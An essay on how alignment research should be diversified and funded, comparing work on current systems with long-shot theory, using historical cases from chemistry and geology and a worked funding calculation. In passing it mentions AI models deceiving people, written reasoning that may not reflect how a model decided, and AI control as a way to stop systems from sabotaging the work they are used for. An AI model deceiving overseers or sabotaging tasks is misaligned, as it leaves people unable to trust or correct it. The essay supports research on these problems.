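Many current agendas share assumptions. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment relies on many, including that models will learn roughly human concepts and that deceiving people on the first attempt will be hard for them. Tools for reading or steering a model's internal activity depend on developers keeping to similar designs. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that writing reflects how the model reached its answer.

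Arb Research also labels many agendas by how difficult an alignment problem they are meant to handle, from average to worst case. Funders could use these labels to check whether their grants all depend on the same optimistic assumption about difficulty. But the labels are only guesses, and two agendas with different labels can still share an unnoticed assumption.

### Test current systems or look for a better theory?

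People who favour concentrating on current systems argue that this work gives faster feedback. A researcher who tries to detect deception in a real model can find out within weeks whether a method works, and may produce something developers can use immediately. Some interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere now use simple tools on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole network, an approach Arb Research calls pragmatic interpretability. If the most capable systems arrive soon and resemble today's, working on current systems is probably the best use of most researchers' time.

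Supporters of long-shot theory reply that a method can do well on every available test and still not lead to an understanding of much more capable systems. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, an online post, recounts from memory a conversation in which Ryan Greenblatt thought AI control offered a workable plan for the near future, while John Wentworth doubted that it would lead to better paradigms. Wentworth did not call his own agenda, natural abstractions, a good paradigm either, but he thought it was likely to produce one closer to the right paradigm, which he guessed was "maybe 3" paradigms away.

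Greenblatt replied that he did not remember the conversation and would describe the aim of control as getting a huge amount of useful work out of AI systems, which might include help with aligning more capable ones. The two aims are compatible, but work on one takes people away from the other. If each of Wentworth's three paradigms took ten years, his route would take until the 2050s, unless AI systems sped it up. Control could help even if nobody finds a better paradigm, but only while people can still prevent sabotage by the systems they are using.

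Other researchers defend pluralism more broadly. Some distinguish four levels at which a field can diversify: the tools one researcher uses, the approaches to a given problem, the ways of making that problem precise, and the choice of problem. They expect the most benefit from varying the approaches and the ways of making a problem precise. Varying the choice of problem is riskier in alignment, because people may drift towards easier questions and leave the hard one unsolved.

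Nineteenth-century chemists knew that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. If water is HO, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if water is H₂O, it weighs sixteen times as much. Nobody could weigh an atom directly, so chemists couldn't tell from this ratio which formula was right. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues that they made progress by keeping several systems in use, based on weights, volumes, electrical decomposition and the substitution of one element for another. By the 1860s they had combined several of these systems and agreed on H₂O. But some fields have done well with much less variety. Linguists, for example, reconstructed much of the ancestor of most European languages with essentially one method.

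Pluralism does not explain how a field eventually agrees. One view is that researchers without a shared framework must spend a lot of time explaining their own frameworks to each other. Another is that paradigms come from impressive results. Kuhn thought that a paradigm wins by doing better than its rivals on a few problems that researchers already consider urgent. On this view, alignment researchers should find a problem that other camps care about and solve it with their own methods.

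The older cases mostly support the view that results matter more. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar and the neural networks' victory in the 2012 image contest both won followers. Turing's analysis of calculation, which persuaded Gödel, is the best counterexample. One reader of the post about Wentworth and Greenblatt also named the definition of computability as a case where a new idea cleared up everyone's confusion, but thought such cases were uncommon. Even results win followers only when there is some agreement on which problems matter, and a new framework usually takes time to produce results.

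How to divide funding between testing current systems and theory depends largely on how likely future systems are to resemble today's. Suppose a funder can support ten teams. A team that tests current systems has a 20% chance of success if future systems resemble today's and no chance otherwise, while a theory team has a 5% chance either way. If the probability of resemblance is 50%, five teams of each kind have a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 45% for ten testing teams. If it is 90%, ten testing teams have an 80% chance, compared with 69% for the even split. With these numbers, including at least one theory team raises the chance of at least one success whenever the probability of resemblance is below about 71%.

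The 5% for the theory teams is the least reliable number in this calculation. People who trust theory think researchers can recognise progress in understanding before they can test it on a capable system. Sceptics think an untested theory is likely to go wrong without anyone noticing, which would make 5% too high. People also disagree about how much time is left and how many researchers an agenda needs, and both affect the estimate, since a small group with five years left may have almost no chance. Funders who disagree about the division could start by writing down their own estimates of these quantities.

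### Three modest practices, and what they cost

Partial survival and revival were common enough in the older fields to justify some cheap precautions. One is to record why work on an agenda stopped, whether because someone refuted the central claim, the results were weak, or the money ran out, and what would make another attempt worthwhile. A good record for neural networks in 1970 would have included the missing training method and the slow computers, neither of which was still an obstacle by 2012. Such records would also help funders because, as Wu and O'Connor point out, important information often fails to spread even in established sciences, where people continue to cite papers approvingly long after journals have retracted them.

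These records take time to write, and honest ones may embarrass people looking for their next job. They can also do harm if they sound too final, as *Perceptrons* did to many readers. A record should therefore separate what someone has shown from what they suspect.

Funders can also keep funding some small efforts. Kitcher's examples include Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly all chemists had dropped it, and the geologist Alexander du Toit, who developed Wegener's idea of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s. Both were probably unreasonable as individuals, but their fields lost little by having a few such people. Du Toit's work arguably helped geology, though all chemistry got from Priestley's defense was a more thorough test of a wrong theory.

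Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders could give most of their money to the most promising work and smaller amounts to the rest, with long-term grants for groups that would otherwise close. They also mention lotteries. Reviewers could reject the hopeless proposals and choose among the others at random, because experts are probably better at spotting clear failures than at picking winners. This would be easier in alignment than in many fields, because a few large funders supply much of the money that does not come from companies.

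Supporting ten small agendas with three people each would take 30 people, or 6% of the number working on iterative alignment. At a survival rate of one in five, about eight of the ten would leave no core idea in the eventual consensus. The people working on these agendas are also less likely to get credit for a discovery. One reader of *Science advances one funeral at a time* thought that a founder whose company fails is more likely to get another investment than a scientist whose unusual idea fails is to get another grant. Funders could promise to support a researcher's next project too, but that would cost more. Three people may be wasted on an agenda that clearly needs a critical mass of researchers, and a good record of the work would preserve it better.

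The remaining practice is to fund results that would be useful under several theories, as Du Fay's two kinds of electricity and Fourier's heat equation were. In alignment, Arb Research lists 5 to 20 people who study strange behaviour in language models, such as learning that A is B without being able to infer that B is A. They hope this work will help theorists, as studying language problems caused by brain damage has helped psychologists understand the mind. Datasets, deliberately misaligned test models and general theorems could also be useful to researchers who hold different theories.

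Funders may support too much of this work because it is easier to justify than a bet on one theory. Facts about current models can go out of date, and better tools for studying models can also help companies make those models more capable. Someone must also eventually propose an explanation, as Franklin did for electricity.
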